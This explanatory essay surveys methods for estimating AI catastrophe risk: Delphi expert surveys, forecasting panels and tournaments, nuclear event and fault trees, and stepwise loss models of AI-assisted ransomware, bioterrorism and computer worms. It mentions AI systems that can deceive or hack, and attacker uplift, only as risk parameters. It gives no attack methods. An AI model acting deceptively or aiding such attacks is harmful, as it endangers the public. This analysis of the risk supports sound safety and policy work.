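Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. Each had at least two years' relevant experience or three substantial research contributions. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk, from toxic content to weapons, but participants rated severity only for those in which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

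For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The scale covered ten areas of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 Negligible | none, or minor injuries | under $10,000 | at most minor violations |
| 2 Minor | moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | election interference |
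| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | over 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | global democratic collapse |

The levels don't match well across columns. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. A loss of $50 billion fits no level, because they raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion after test participants found it too low. They explain that some AI-related risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year.

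The experts rated each risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", nobody adds AI-specific safeguards beyond existing practice. These five risks had the highest average severity in that scenario:

| Risk | Raters | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophic harm | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
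| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can deceive, hack or help to build weapons, whether the harm comes from misuse, the system's own goals or an accident. Of the 24 risks, 18 had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. In the other scenario, with "pragmatic" and cost-effective safeguards, the chance of catastrophic harm fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities and 7% for competitive dynamics, the race between developers or states. Five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%.

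The intervals show how much the panel's average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not the range in which the true probability probably lies. Saeri and colleagues say that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies" and that small changes to the scale could move some risks above or below the 10% threshold. The headline on the study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, omits this warning and states that 18 risks "carry" a probability of 10% or more.

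Mean severity is a poor guide for ranking risks because it averages ordinal scores. One step up this scale can mean a hundredfold or greater increase in dollar losses, so the catastrophic level accounts for nearly all of the expected loss. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics have the same mean severity, 3.49, but their probabilities of catastrophe imply that the expected loss from dangerous capabilities is about 30% higher, if an average catastrophe costs the same for both.

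The experts also rated the vulnerability of seven kinds of actor and 14 sectors from 1 to 5. AI users and "affected stakeholders", such as employees subject to an AI system's decisions, had median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, while companies that supply computing power and data mostly had medians of 2. The experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. They agreed much more at the top of the scale than in the middle. Of the actor-risk pairs with a median of 5, 81% met the study's test for consensus, compared with 14% of those with a median of 3.

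These ratings are hard to use in a risk score. The study defines vulnerability as exposure plus sensitivity, so multiplying the rating by a separate exposure score counts exposure twice. The ratings also don't help much with the blackout, because the study groups electricity companies in the same sector as shops, warehouses and transport.

### Forecasts of more specific events

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and combine forecasts, runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results from May and June 2026. Respondents estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median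 estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

Both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that such an event, assuming it happens, would come by 2031, and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. The causes they mentioned most often were errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks, both of which are close to the official's blackout.

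The panel also considered a far larger catastrophe, in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The answers depended strongly on how fast AI advances by 2030:

| Median expert forecast of an AI catastrophe | by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Reporting only the median of experts' forecasts leaves out a great deal of uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in its panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. If that variation is measured as variance, a single expert's range understates the total uncertainty by a factor of about 1.4, because it leaves out the disagreement between experts.

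In a separate study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the risk in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Some other AI capabilities raised the estimate by a similar amount. It was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but fell to 0.4% if there were also protections against jailbreaks and a legal duty for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

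This gives an uplift factor of five for a risk score. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a simple model and reaches a similar factor. It estimates that the yearly risk of an epidemic from a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI gave many more science graduates the necessary skills. The two results aren't fully independent evidence, because the model also draws on expert elicitation.

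Some evidence counts against a factor of five. OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists on the troubleshooting test by April 2025, which met the condition for the 1.5% forecast. But the randomized laboratory trial with models from the middle of that year found no benefit from AI for novices. The trial doesn't refute the forecast, because someone with more training might cause an epidemic, but it suggests that the experts may have assumed too close a link between passing a test and causing an epidemic.

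### The two sets of numbers do not fit together

Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance that at least one catastrophe would happen, and they warn against inferring that it is high, because the outcomes are probably correlated. Still, anyone who puts the individual figures into a risk score is assuming that each is about right, and then they have to be jointly possible. The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how the risks relate to each other:

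| Assumption | Chance of at least one catastrophe in five years |
| --- | --- |
| The risks overlap completely, so the likeliest one includes all the others | 21.5% |
| The five risks with the highest mean severity are independent, and the rest add nothing | 63% |
| Eighteen risks are independent, at exactly 10% each | 85% |

The last row is 1 − 0.9^18. However the risks are related, the probability of at least one catastrophe cannot be below 21.5%, the probability of the most likely one.

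The institute's panel implies a lower figure. Multiplying the experts' 62% by their one-in-four chance of an event by 2031 gives roughly 15%, and the superforecasters' answers give about 17%, though the product of two medians is only an approximation. Yet the panel's event requires 50 deaths instead of a million, has the same threshold for financial damage, and can occur slightly later. If the Delphi catastrophes were single events with deaths or financial losses, each would also count for the panel, so the panel's probability should be higher.

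Overlapping categories explain much of the gap between 85% and the panel's 15%. Saeri and colleagues say that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The same disaster could also count as a result of competitive dynamics, if a developer released the system too early, and of governance failure, if no regulator stopped it, so it would be counted four times. But overlap cannot explain an estimate below 21.5%, and reaching 15% would require the 18 risks to be equivalent to only 1.6 independent ones.

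The scenarios differ too. The 21.5% is for a scenario with no new safeguards, while the panel's forecasters could allow for any safeguards they expected. With pragmatic safeguards, the highest single figures are 12%, which is compatible with 15% if the risks overlap almost completely. That much overlap seems unlikely when the list includes both environmental harm and weapons.

Diffuse harms are probably the largest part of the explanation. The panel asked about an event, while the Delphi scale also covers gradual damage that may never produce a datable event, such as a worldwide loss of privacy or of the ability to tell facts from falsehoods. Financial losses can also add up gradually. One participant thought it would be extremely hard to keep the harm from biased AI systems below $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. The FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in losses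 from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, so five such years would also pass the $100 billion threshold if all the losses were attributed to AI.

It was also unclear how much harm to attribute to AI. Another participant asked whether the study meant absolute harm or harm compared with a world without AI, and gave the example of a formula that overestimates some patients' kidney function and so delays their transplants. Those deaths could be counted in full, or only to the extent that they exceed what the next best method would cause. A reader commenting on *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a forum post about the study, raised the same doubt about all 24 risks, since AI might just be getting associated with dangers that existed anyway. A risk score for AI needs to measure the harm AI adds, and the Delphi figures may include much more than that.

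The two studies also summarise their experts' answers differently. The Delphi percentages are means and the panel's are medians, and for unlikely events a few high answers can pull the mean far above the median. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* provides an extreme case. In that study, 22 people who disagreed about AI discussed the chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put the chance at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. If 12 sceptics and 10 concerned people each gave their group's figure, the median would be 0.12% and the mean 9.2%. If two of the sceptics gave the concerned group's figure instead, the median would rise to 20% but the mean only to 11%.

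The mean isn't always higher. For the question Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, with a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, 135 users of the forecasting site had a median of 75% and a mean of 64% in January 2025. That event seemed likely, so the stragglers were on the low side. (It also shows how much the threshold matters. The required damage is a hundredth of the institute's, and the probability by the end of 2031 is about five times as high.)

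Saeri and colleagues report that their experts "diverge sharply" on the probability of the catastrophic level, which is where the mean and median differ most. They have published their data, so anyone can calculate the medians. The mean is the right choice for an expected annual loss if every expert is equally likely to be right, but it gives the most concerned experts great influence, so it matters how the panel was selected.

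The question format may have raised the Delphi figures further. People who divide probability among listed categories tend to drift towards equal shares (partition dependence). The question had five levels, so an equal share was 20%. An expert who believed a catastrophe had a 1% chance would report almost 6% after moving a quarter of the way towards equal shares, and 10.5% after moving halfway. Nobody has measured this effect in the study, but it would fit the results, in which all 24 risks, including toxic content, stayed above 5% even with safeguards.

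The Forecasting Research Institute has also had trouble with question formats. According to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*, it corrected its report after readers noticed an error in how it had presented one question, which involved predicting other people's judgement. Its 2026 panel gave a probability for 2050 and then a timetable, so nobody directly stated a 15% chance by 2031, and a direct question might have produced a different answer.

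The way participants were selected probably widened the gap. Some Delphi participants nominated themselves, and 20% of the 826 people the team invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues accept that such volunteers may be more worried than other experts, and may be most worried about their own specialities. One question partly avoids this problem because it let all participants choose their top three concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, and power centralisation second, with 23.5%, so both ranked high on either measure. Overreliance on AI was eighth among the top concerns but only 20th for severity. The study is therefore better evidence that weapons and cyberattacks belong near the top of a ranking than that they have a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe.

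Diffuse harms can explain why false information or inequality scored so high, but they explain the scores for weapons and cyberattacks less well, because a catastrophe of that kind would usually be a single event. For those risks, the use of mean estimates, the question format and the choice of experts probably matter more. Whatever the mix of causes, the official shouldn't multiply 21% by the cost of a sudden attack, since the 21% may not be the probability of such an attack.

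### The record of the 2022 tournament

The best test so far of expert forecasts about existential risk is a tournament the institute held from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and the institute rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments.

The groups disagreed most about the worst outcomes. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, reports that the specialists gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and the superforecasters 1%. The superforecasters put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%, and extinction at 0.0001%, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities is about 2,000 times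 that 0.01%, but the comparison is unfair because the tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, while the Delphi scale starts at one million deaths.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Their subjects included bioweapons, renewable energy, nuclear weapons and AI benchmarks (Forecasting Research Institute, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*). Overall, the superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate (Forecasting Research Institute, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*), so these results don't show which group to trust about extinction.

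Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by then at 2.3%, and the specialists at 8.6%. Most of the biosecurity panel likewise expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but o3 did so within months of the survey.

These errors are a reason to expect dangerous capabilities sooner than a panel predicts, but they don't show that the panel has underestimated the harm. A forecaster can be wrong about when AI will pass a virology test and still be right that few people would use AI to start an epidemic. The official can use the panel's forecast of the harm if AI has the capability, and check current test results to decide whether it already does.

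The years since 2022 also can't show which extinction forecast is better. If the risk is spread evenly up to 2100, a 6% chance of extinction means about 0.24% in the first three years, and a 1% chance means about 0.04%. Humanity's survival to 2025 is therefore only about 1.002 times as likely under the superforecasters' 1% forecast as under the 6% forecast.

### Why accuracy on common events proves little about rare ones

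A forecaster is calibrated if events to which she gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. A few dozen such forecasts give a fair idea of whether she is, but testing much smaller probabilities takes far more forecasts. Suppose all 38 of the tournament's resolved questions had been about separate unlikely events, and none had happened. That result would have had a 96% chance if each event's probability was one in 1,000 and a 68% chance if it was one in 100, a ratio of only 1.4 to 1 in favour of the lower figure. For the official's blackout, buying transformers would be a marginal purchase at one in 1,000 and an excellent one at one in 100.

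Forecasting tournaments give people little reason to distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance. A common way to score forecasts, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event doesn't happen, the penalty is 0.0001 points for a forecast of 1% and 0.000001 for a forecast of 0.1%. Both are tiny compared with the penalty for one bad forecast about an election. Forecasters can therefore have excellent average scores without having learned to tell a risk of one in 100 from one in 1,000.

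Some evidence suggests that people can make fine distinctions between small probabilities. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* describes four large tournaments that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Barbara Mellers and Jeffrey Friedman, who studied how people express geopolitical forecasts, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that forecasts become less accurate when people have to use words, or scales with too few categories, and that precise numbers help most with very rare events such as mass atrocities. That is another argument against rating an unprecedented hazard from 1 to 5. But atrocities do occur, so forecasters can learn from past cases and researchers can check the forecasts, neither of which is possible for an AI-run blackout.

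Karger himself says the tournament's extinction figures seem very high, and cautions that researchers don't know how to elicit such forecasts. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists better, validated methods for low-probability forecasts among the institute's aims for later tournaments. Cooke's model doesn't avoid the problem, because its test questions need known answers and so have to be about things that happen. An expert who is calibrated on last year's fraud losses may still be far off on a first catastrophe.

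Good test questions can at least expose experts' overconfidence on closely related topics. The institute's experts predicted that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would reach $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The official could ask her own panel to make similar forecasts and to predict the number of agent intrusions next year or the result of the next AISI test. She could then give less weight to members whose ranges keep missing the answer.

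She can use the institute's panel to set an upper limit on the probability of the blackout. A blackout with $100 billion of damage would count as one of the panel's AI-driven events, so it can't be more likely than all of those events together. The panel's estimate of roughly 15% by 2031 works out at about 3% a year, which doesn't rule out even her highest estimate of 1%. But she can now ask what share of the events the panel expects would be blackouts of this kind. The transformers break even at a blackout probability of 0.05% a year, so they are worth buying if that share is more than about one in 60. Grid engineers and security specialists can debate the share more usefully than the yearly probability of something none of them has seen.

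## Models that break an event into steps

Many of the steps that could lead to an AI-run blackout have happened before. Hackers have broken into companies, alarms have failed and repair crews have arrived late. The official can therefore estimate the steps separately and combine the estimates. She did this crudely when she multiplied five intrusions a year by three guessed probabilities, and got a yearly chance of 0.0005% or 0.5% depending on the guesses. Nuclear engineers developed a more careful version of this method half a century ago, for a type of accident that also had no recorded cases.

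### A meltdown that had never happened

In 1975 the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, published the Reactor Safety Study, usually called WASH-1400. In the 1960s experts had realised that a melting core could breach the physical barriers that regulators had assumed would contain even the worst accident, so someone had to work out how likely a meltdown was. No large commercial water-cooled reactor had ever had one. US plants had run for roughly 200 reactor-years, so the rule of three could show only that the yearly probability was below about 1.5% per reactor.

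The study used two kinds of diagram. An *event tree* starts with something going wrong, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches at each safeguard according to whether the plant has electric power, whether the emergency cooling starts, and whether the containment building holds. Each path ends in an outcome. To get the frequency of that outcome, the analyst multiplies the frequency of the first event by the probability of every branch along the path.

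A *fault tree* runs in the opposite direction. It starts with a failure, such as "the emergency cooling does not start", and works back to its possible causes. Causes that must all occur together meet at an AND gate, where the analyst multiplies their probabilities if they are independent. Causes that are each sufficient meet at an OR gate. For two independent causes A and B, the OR gate gives:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

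Fault trees supply the branch probabilities for the event tree, which lets engineers estimate the probability of an event that has never been recorded. Nobody had seen a meltdown, but pumps, valves and diesel generators failed often enough for engineers to count the failures.

The study estimated about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, some 300 times lower than the limit from the record alone. The study drew heavy criticism. A review group appointed by the NRC approved of the method but concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable.

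Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe, but the study had found that smaller leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. However, its overall estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years implied only about a 2% chance of a melt in the 400 or so reactor-years that US plants had run by then. One accident isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the study was better at ranking the causes than at estimating how often they would lead to disaster.

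### A tree for the blackout

The official's chain of guesses is a simple event tree, from intrusion to blackout. One guess was that engineers would fail to contain one attack in 20. She can replace that guess with a small fault tree, shown here with invented numbers. Containment fails if operators miss the attack (3%). It also fails if the remote shut-off doesn't work (10%) and crews then can't run the grid by hand (20%). If all three failures are independent, the last two happen together 2% of the time. An OR gate combines the two routes to failure by adding their chances and subtracting the chance of both, which gives 3% + 2% − 0.06%, or about 5%.

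They probably aren't independent, because both the shut-off and the crews need working communications. A *Bayesian network* can represent this. It is a diagram in which each node is an event or quantity, and arrows show which nodes affect the probabilities of others. Suppose the official adds a node for communications and gives the other two nodes separate probabilities for each of its states:

| Communications | Chance of this state | Shut-off fails | Hand operation fails | Both fail |
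| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working | 92% | 3% | 14% | 0.4% |
| Down | 8% | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Overall | | 10% | 20% | 6.9% |

The shut-off and the crews are each as reliable as before, but the chance that both fail rises from 2% to 6.9%, and the chance that containment fails almost doubles, to nearly 10%. Analysts can also update the network's probabilities during an event. Once the shut-off has failed, the chance that hand operation fails too rises from 20% to 69%, because the communications are probably down.

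Real plants have the same problem. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to insulation while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire burned cables that served several safety systems. An analyst who had multiplied the failure rates of those systems would have thought it almost impossible for them to fail together.

### Nine models of cybercrime

SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk management, has adapted these methods to attackers who use AI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Two of the nine cover sabotage at small and large infrastructure sites, which is the closest any of them comes to the official's blackout. All nine have the same form:

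expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

The team took a public catalogue of 14 kinds of step in a cyberattack and kept those whose failure would stop the attack. They decided against drawing a full tree of every route into a network because they would have had to treat one network as typical of thousands, with little data on it and too many probabilities to estimate.

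Their most detailed example is ransomware against companies with 75 to 250 employees. They first estimated a baseline, meaning the loss if attackers had no useful help from AI:

| Factor | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal groups, each of about ten people | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Ransom per successful attack, counting victims who refuse to pay | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
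| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

Success depends on nine steps, each with an uncertain probability whose most likely value is between 50% and 90%. Multiplying these values gives a 6.4% chance of success. With the damage rounded to $0.8 million, the baseline is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

Each input has its own chain of assumptions. To get ten groups, the team started from an estimated 700 criminal affiliates and assumed that about 200 of them were organised groups. The team then assumed that 40% of those groups attack companies of this size, that 40% of the remainder both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of what was left get in by the route in the scenario. The percentages come mostly from security companies' surveys, whose results often differ.

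The estimate of 200 attempts shows how an assumption, here the success rate, can enter a model twice. One figure behind the estimate, 350 attempts a year, came from dividing the number of known successes by an assumed success rate of 10%. Using the model's own rate of 6.4% would give about 550, which is above the team's range. The team gave more weight to how many attacks ten people could manage in a year, so the effect on the total is probably modest. Readers can find the inconsistency only because the calculation is public.

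### From benchmark scores to dollars

Murray and colleagues then asked cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI changes each factor. They approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Using the IDEA protocol, the experts estimated what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve hacking problems up to a given difficulty. The problems came from two benchmarks, which are only loose proxies for some factors, such as the size of a ransom. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, in each round.

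Repeating that for all nine scenarios was too much work, so the human experts covered only the ransomware scenario described above. For the other eight, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented specialists, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

The team then combined the estimates by *Monte Carlo simulation*. A computer draws a random value for each factor from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. The results form a distribution of possible losses instead of a single number. The ransomware attack's probability of success would be 0.1% if all nine steps were at the bottom of their ranges and 43% if all were at the top, but the simulation shows how unlikely those combinations are.

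Each draw takes all its values from the same expert, which preserves correlations between the experts' estimates of different factors. Suppose each group tries once, and one expert expects 5 groups with a 2% success rate while another expects 50 groups with a 20% success rate. Averaging each factor first gives 27.5 groups at 11%, or about 3 successes. Multiplying within each expert first gives 0.1 and 10 successes, which average about 5. The second method gives the right average of the two experts' views. The first gives too low a result because it ignores that the expert who expects more groups also expects them to succeed more often.

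### What the cyber models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected loss was higher with the AI systems of late 2025 than without AI. Amateur phishing had the largest proportional increase. The increases came mainly from additional attackers in some scenarios and from a higher success rate or greater damage in others.

The expected loss fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. Part of the explanation the language model gave was that current AI tools could slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues point out another cause. The language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, and this lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same. Their formula for the mean of a quantity is:

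mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

If the lowest, most likely and highest numbers of criminal groups are 1, 10 and 40, the mean is 13.5. If they are 5, 10 and 15, the mean is 10, and the expected loss would fall by about a quarter even though nobody had concluded that AI reduces crime. So the two decreases may be partly artefacts, and all the results outside the human-estimated scenario are weak evidence.

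The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This may be partly because probabilities can't exceed 100%. One expert, asked how AI would change a factor, gave a number that was a third of the baseline, possibly because they had overlooked the baseline.

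On the one scenario that both covered, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. Errors like these multiply, so if two quantities are each 70% too low, their product is too low by a factor of about 11. As a result, the experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger, in some cases more than ten times as large.

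Even the language model's own results for that scenario have a very wide range. With the AI of late 2025, the yearly loss runs from $8.8 million to $1.7 billion, with a most likely value of about $103 million. With an AI that could solve every problem in both benchmarks, it runs from $30 million to $2.9 billion, with a most likely value of $196 million. (The first most likely value is almost the same as the baseline of $102 million, but the team got the baseline by simple multiplication, so the two aren't comparable.)

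Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and think the models are more useful for comparisons. The late-2025 level is out of date. The best AI system they considered for one benchmark solved 55% of the problems, and newer systems have since broken through AISI's hardest simulated network. The models' estimates also tend to be higher because they assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous abilities and that defenders don't respond.

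### Two models of rarer events

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) has modelled two hazards with far less history than ransomware. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* breaks an epidemic caused by a lone attacker into six parameters: the number of people with a given level of training, the share with the necessary laboratory skills, the share the authorities would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attempt causes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. Its author, Luca Righetti, used base rates from other fields for steps without precedent.

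Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. The "with AI" column is based on three assumptions: AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates with the laboratory skills by ten percentage points, it also helps with planning, and nobody adds further safeguards.

| | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People able to carry out the technical steps (author) | 89,000 | 981,000 |
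| Yearly chance of an epidemic (author) | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic (reviewers' median) | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Expected deaths a year (author) | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Expected deaths a year (reviewers' median) | 2,000 | 8,000 |

The number of capable people rises 11-fold but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people are in groups that the model treats as less likely to try than trained biologists. Without a stepwise model, someone who looked only at the spread of skills would have overestimated the increase.

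Over the British register's two-year period, the likelihood score would rise from 2 to 3 using the author's figures and from 1 to 3 using the reviewers'.

The author's estimate of 2,000 expected deaths is the median of a simulated distribution whose 90% range runs from 146 to 35,000. An expected annual loss is calculated from the mean, which is about four times as high, or 8,000, if the distribution is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, as that range suggests.

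GovAI's other model concerns computer worms, malicious programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) consider worms that destroy or encrypt data, a hazard with a short record. They estimate that two worms in 2017 caused about $1 billion (WannaCry) and $10 billion (NotPetya) of damage, and that worse versions could have caused around $100 billion.

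One model estimates the expected damage from a major computer worm by combining how many attackers have the skill, how many would be willing, and how much damage would follow. It assumes that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to do the hardest technical step within three months, and that developers release the AI without safeguards. Under those assumptions, the expected damage from the first major worm rises by roughly $1–10 billion a year.

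Halstead and Righetti also asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters to estimate the total damage directly, because the model might be wrong. The median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled if AI had this ability. The median for total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, between July 2025 and January 2026. The median expert expected AI to reach the assumed level in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative because AI systems improved so much at such tasks in 2026.

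### Bands instead of point estimates

Some analysts avoid precise probabilities. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe one such scheme, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, by Wisakanto and colleagues. Assessors place the likelihood and the severity of a scenario in broad bands that span orders of magnitude, and a matrix turns the two into one of ten risk levels. For the likelihood, the scheme suggests this product:

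P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Bands avoid the false precision of a figure such as 3.7%, but the uncertainty still multiplies. Suppose the official puts the first probability between 10% and 100% and each of the other two between 1% and 10%. The product is then between 0.001% and 1%, a thousandfold range that contains all three of her original estimates for the blackout. The scheme would at least show her that she hasn't narrowed her estimates. The formula also covers only misuse, so she would need a separate one for an AI agent that caused a blackout without anyone directing it to.

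### Should experts estimate the steps or the total?

Critics of stepwise models think it would be better to describe an AI system to experts in detail and ask them directly how much damage it will do in a year. An expert answering that question can allow for things a stepwise model leaves out. For example, if attacks become more profitable, more criminals will attempt them, and if losses grow, companies will spend more on defence and governments may step in. Companies can also use AI to find their own weaknesses before attackers do.

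Effects like these can be larger than the uplift the model measures. If AI makes each ransomware attack 50% more likely to succeed, the loss rises from a baseline of $102 million to $154 million. A model that treats the factors as independent would include only this increase. But if the extra profit attracts 50% more groups, the loss rises to $230 million. If companies then respond with defences that halve the success rate, it falls to $115 million.

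The critics also distrust agreement about steps. If experts agree on every step but not on the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine. Applying the organisers' formula then hides the disagreement instead of resolving it. The critics think engineers learn much more from reactor models than experts learn from multiplying guesses about criminals, because engineers know how a reactor's parts fit together and can calculate results they couldn't have worked out in their heads.

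Defenders of stepwise models reply that people find narrow questions easier to reason about. With a broad question, two experts may give different answers only because they pictured different attacks. Some research on elicitation supports asking about the parts, though it is old and concerned other subjects. Experts answering a broad question must still consider attackers' profits and companies' defences, but they do so privately, where nobody can check their reasoning.

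Breaking an event into steps also shows where the risk comes from, which a single estimate of the total increase does not. This helps a government choose between remedies such as deterring attackers and strengthening defences. Murray and colleagues divide the increase among the factors in proportion to the logarithm of each factor's growth. If AI doubles the number of attackers, multiplies the success rate by 1.5 and multiplies the damage by 1.2, the loss grows 3.6-fold. The extra attackers account for 54% of the growth, the success rate for 32% and the damage for 14%.

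The worm study is a partial test, because it used both approaches. The results were broadly similar, but the respondents had read a draft of the report before answering, so the model's estimate may have influenced their own estimates of the total. The respondents also agreed on the order of magnitude of the risk but disagreed substantially about some of its parameters, such as how willing states would be to release a worm. Their disagreements may have cancelled out, or they may have settled on a plausible total and cared less about the parts.

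The official can use both approaches, but she should ask her experts for an overall estimate before they see any model, and only then ask about the steps. If the two results differ by a factor of 20, either the model lacks something the experts know about, or the experts haven't thought through what their beliefs imply. Finding out which will probably teach her more than averaging the two estimates.

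### Small errors, many steps

Long chains are very sensitive to the probability of each step. In the table below, an event needs ten steps in a row:

| Probability of each step | Probability of all ten |
| --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

In a model with ten steps, raising the probability of every step from 0.8 to 0.9 more than triples the result, yet few people can reliably tell those two probabilities apart. The size of the combined error depends on whether the individual errors share a direction. If each estimate is off by about 12%, some too high and some too low, the result is typically off by a factor of about 1.5. If all ten are too low by that much, the result is too low by a factor of more than three.

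The number of steps can also distort the result. Suppose an expert gives "the attacker reaches the controls" a probability of 0.8. An analyst then splits this into two steps, and the expert gives each one 0.8 because that feels about right for a difficult task. The product is 0.64, although nobody has learned anything new. To stay consistent, the expert would have to give each step about 0.89. An analyst who wants a low estimate can therefore get one by adding steps.

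### Steps that depend on each other

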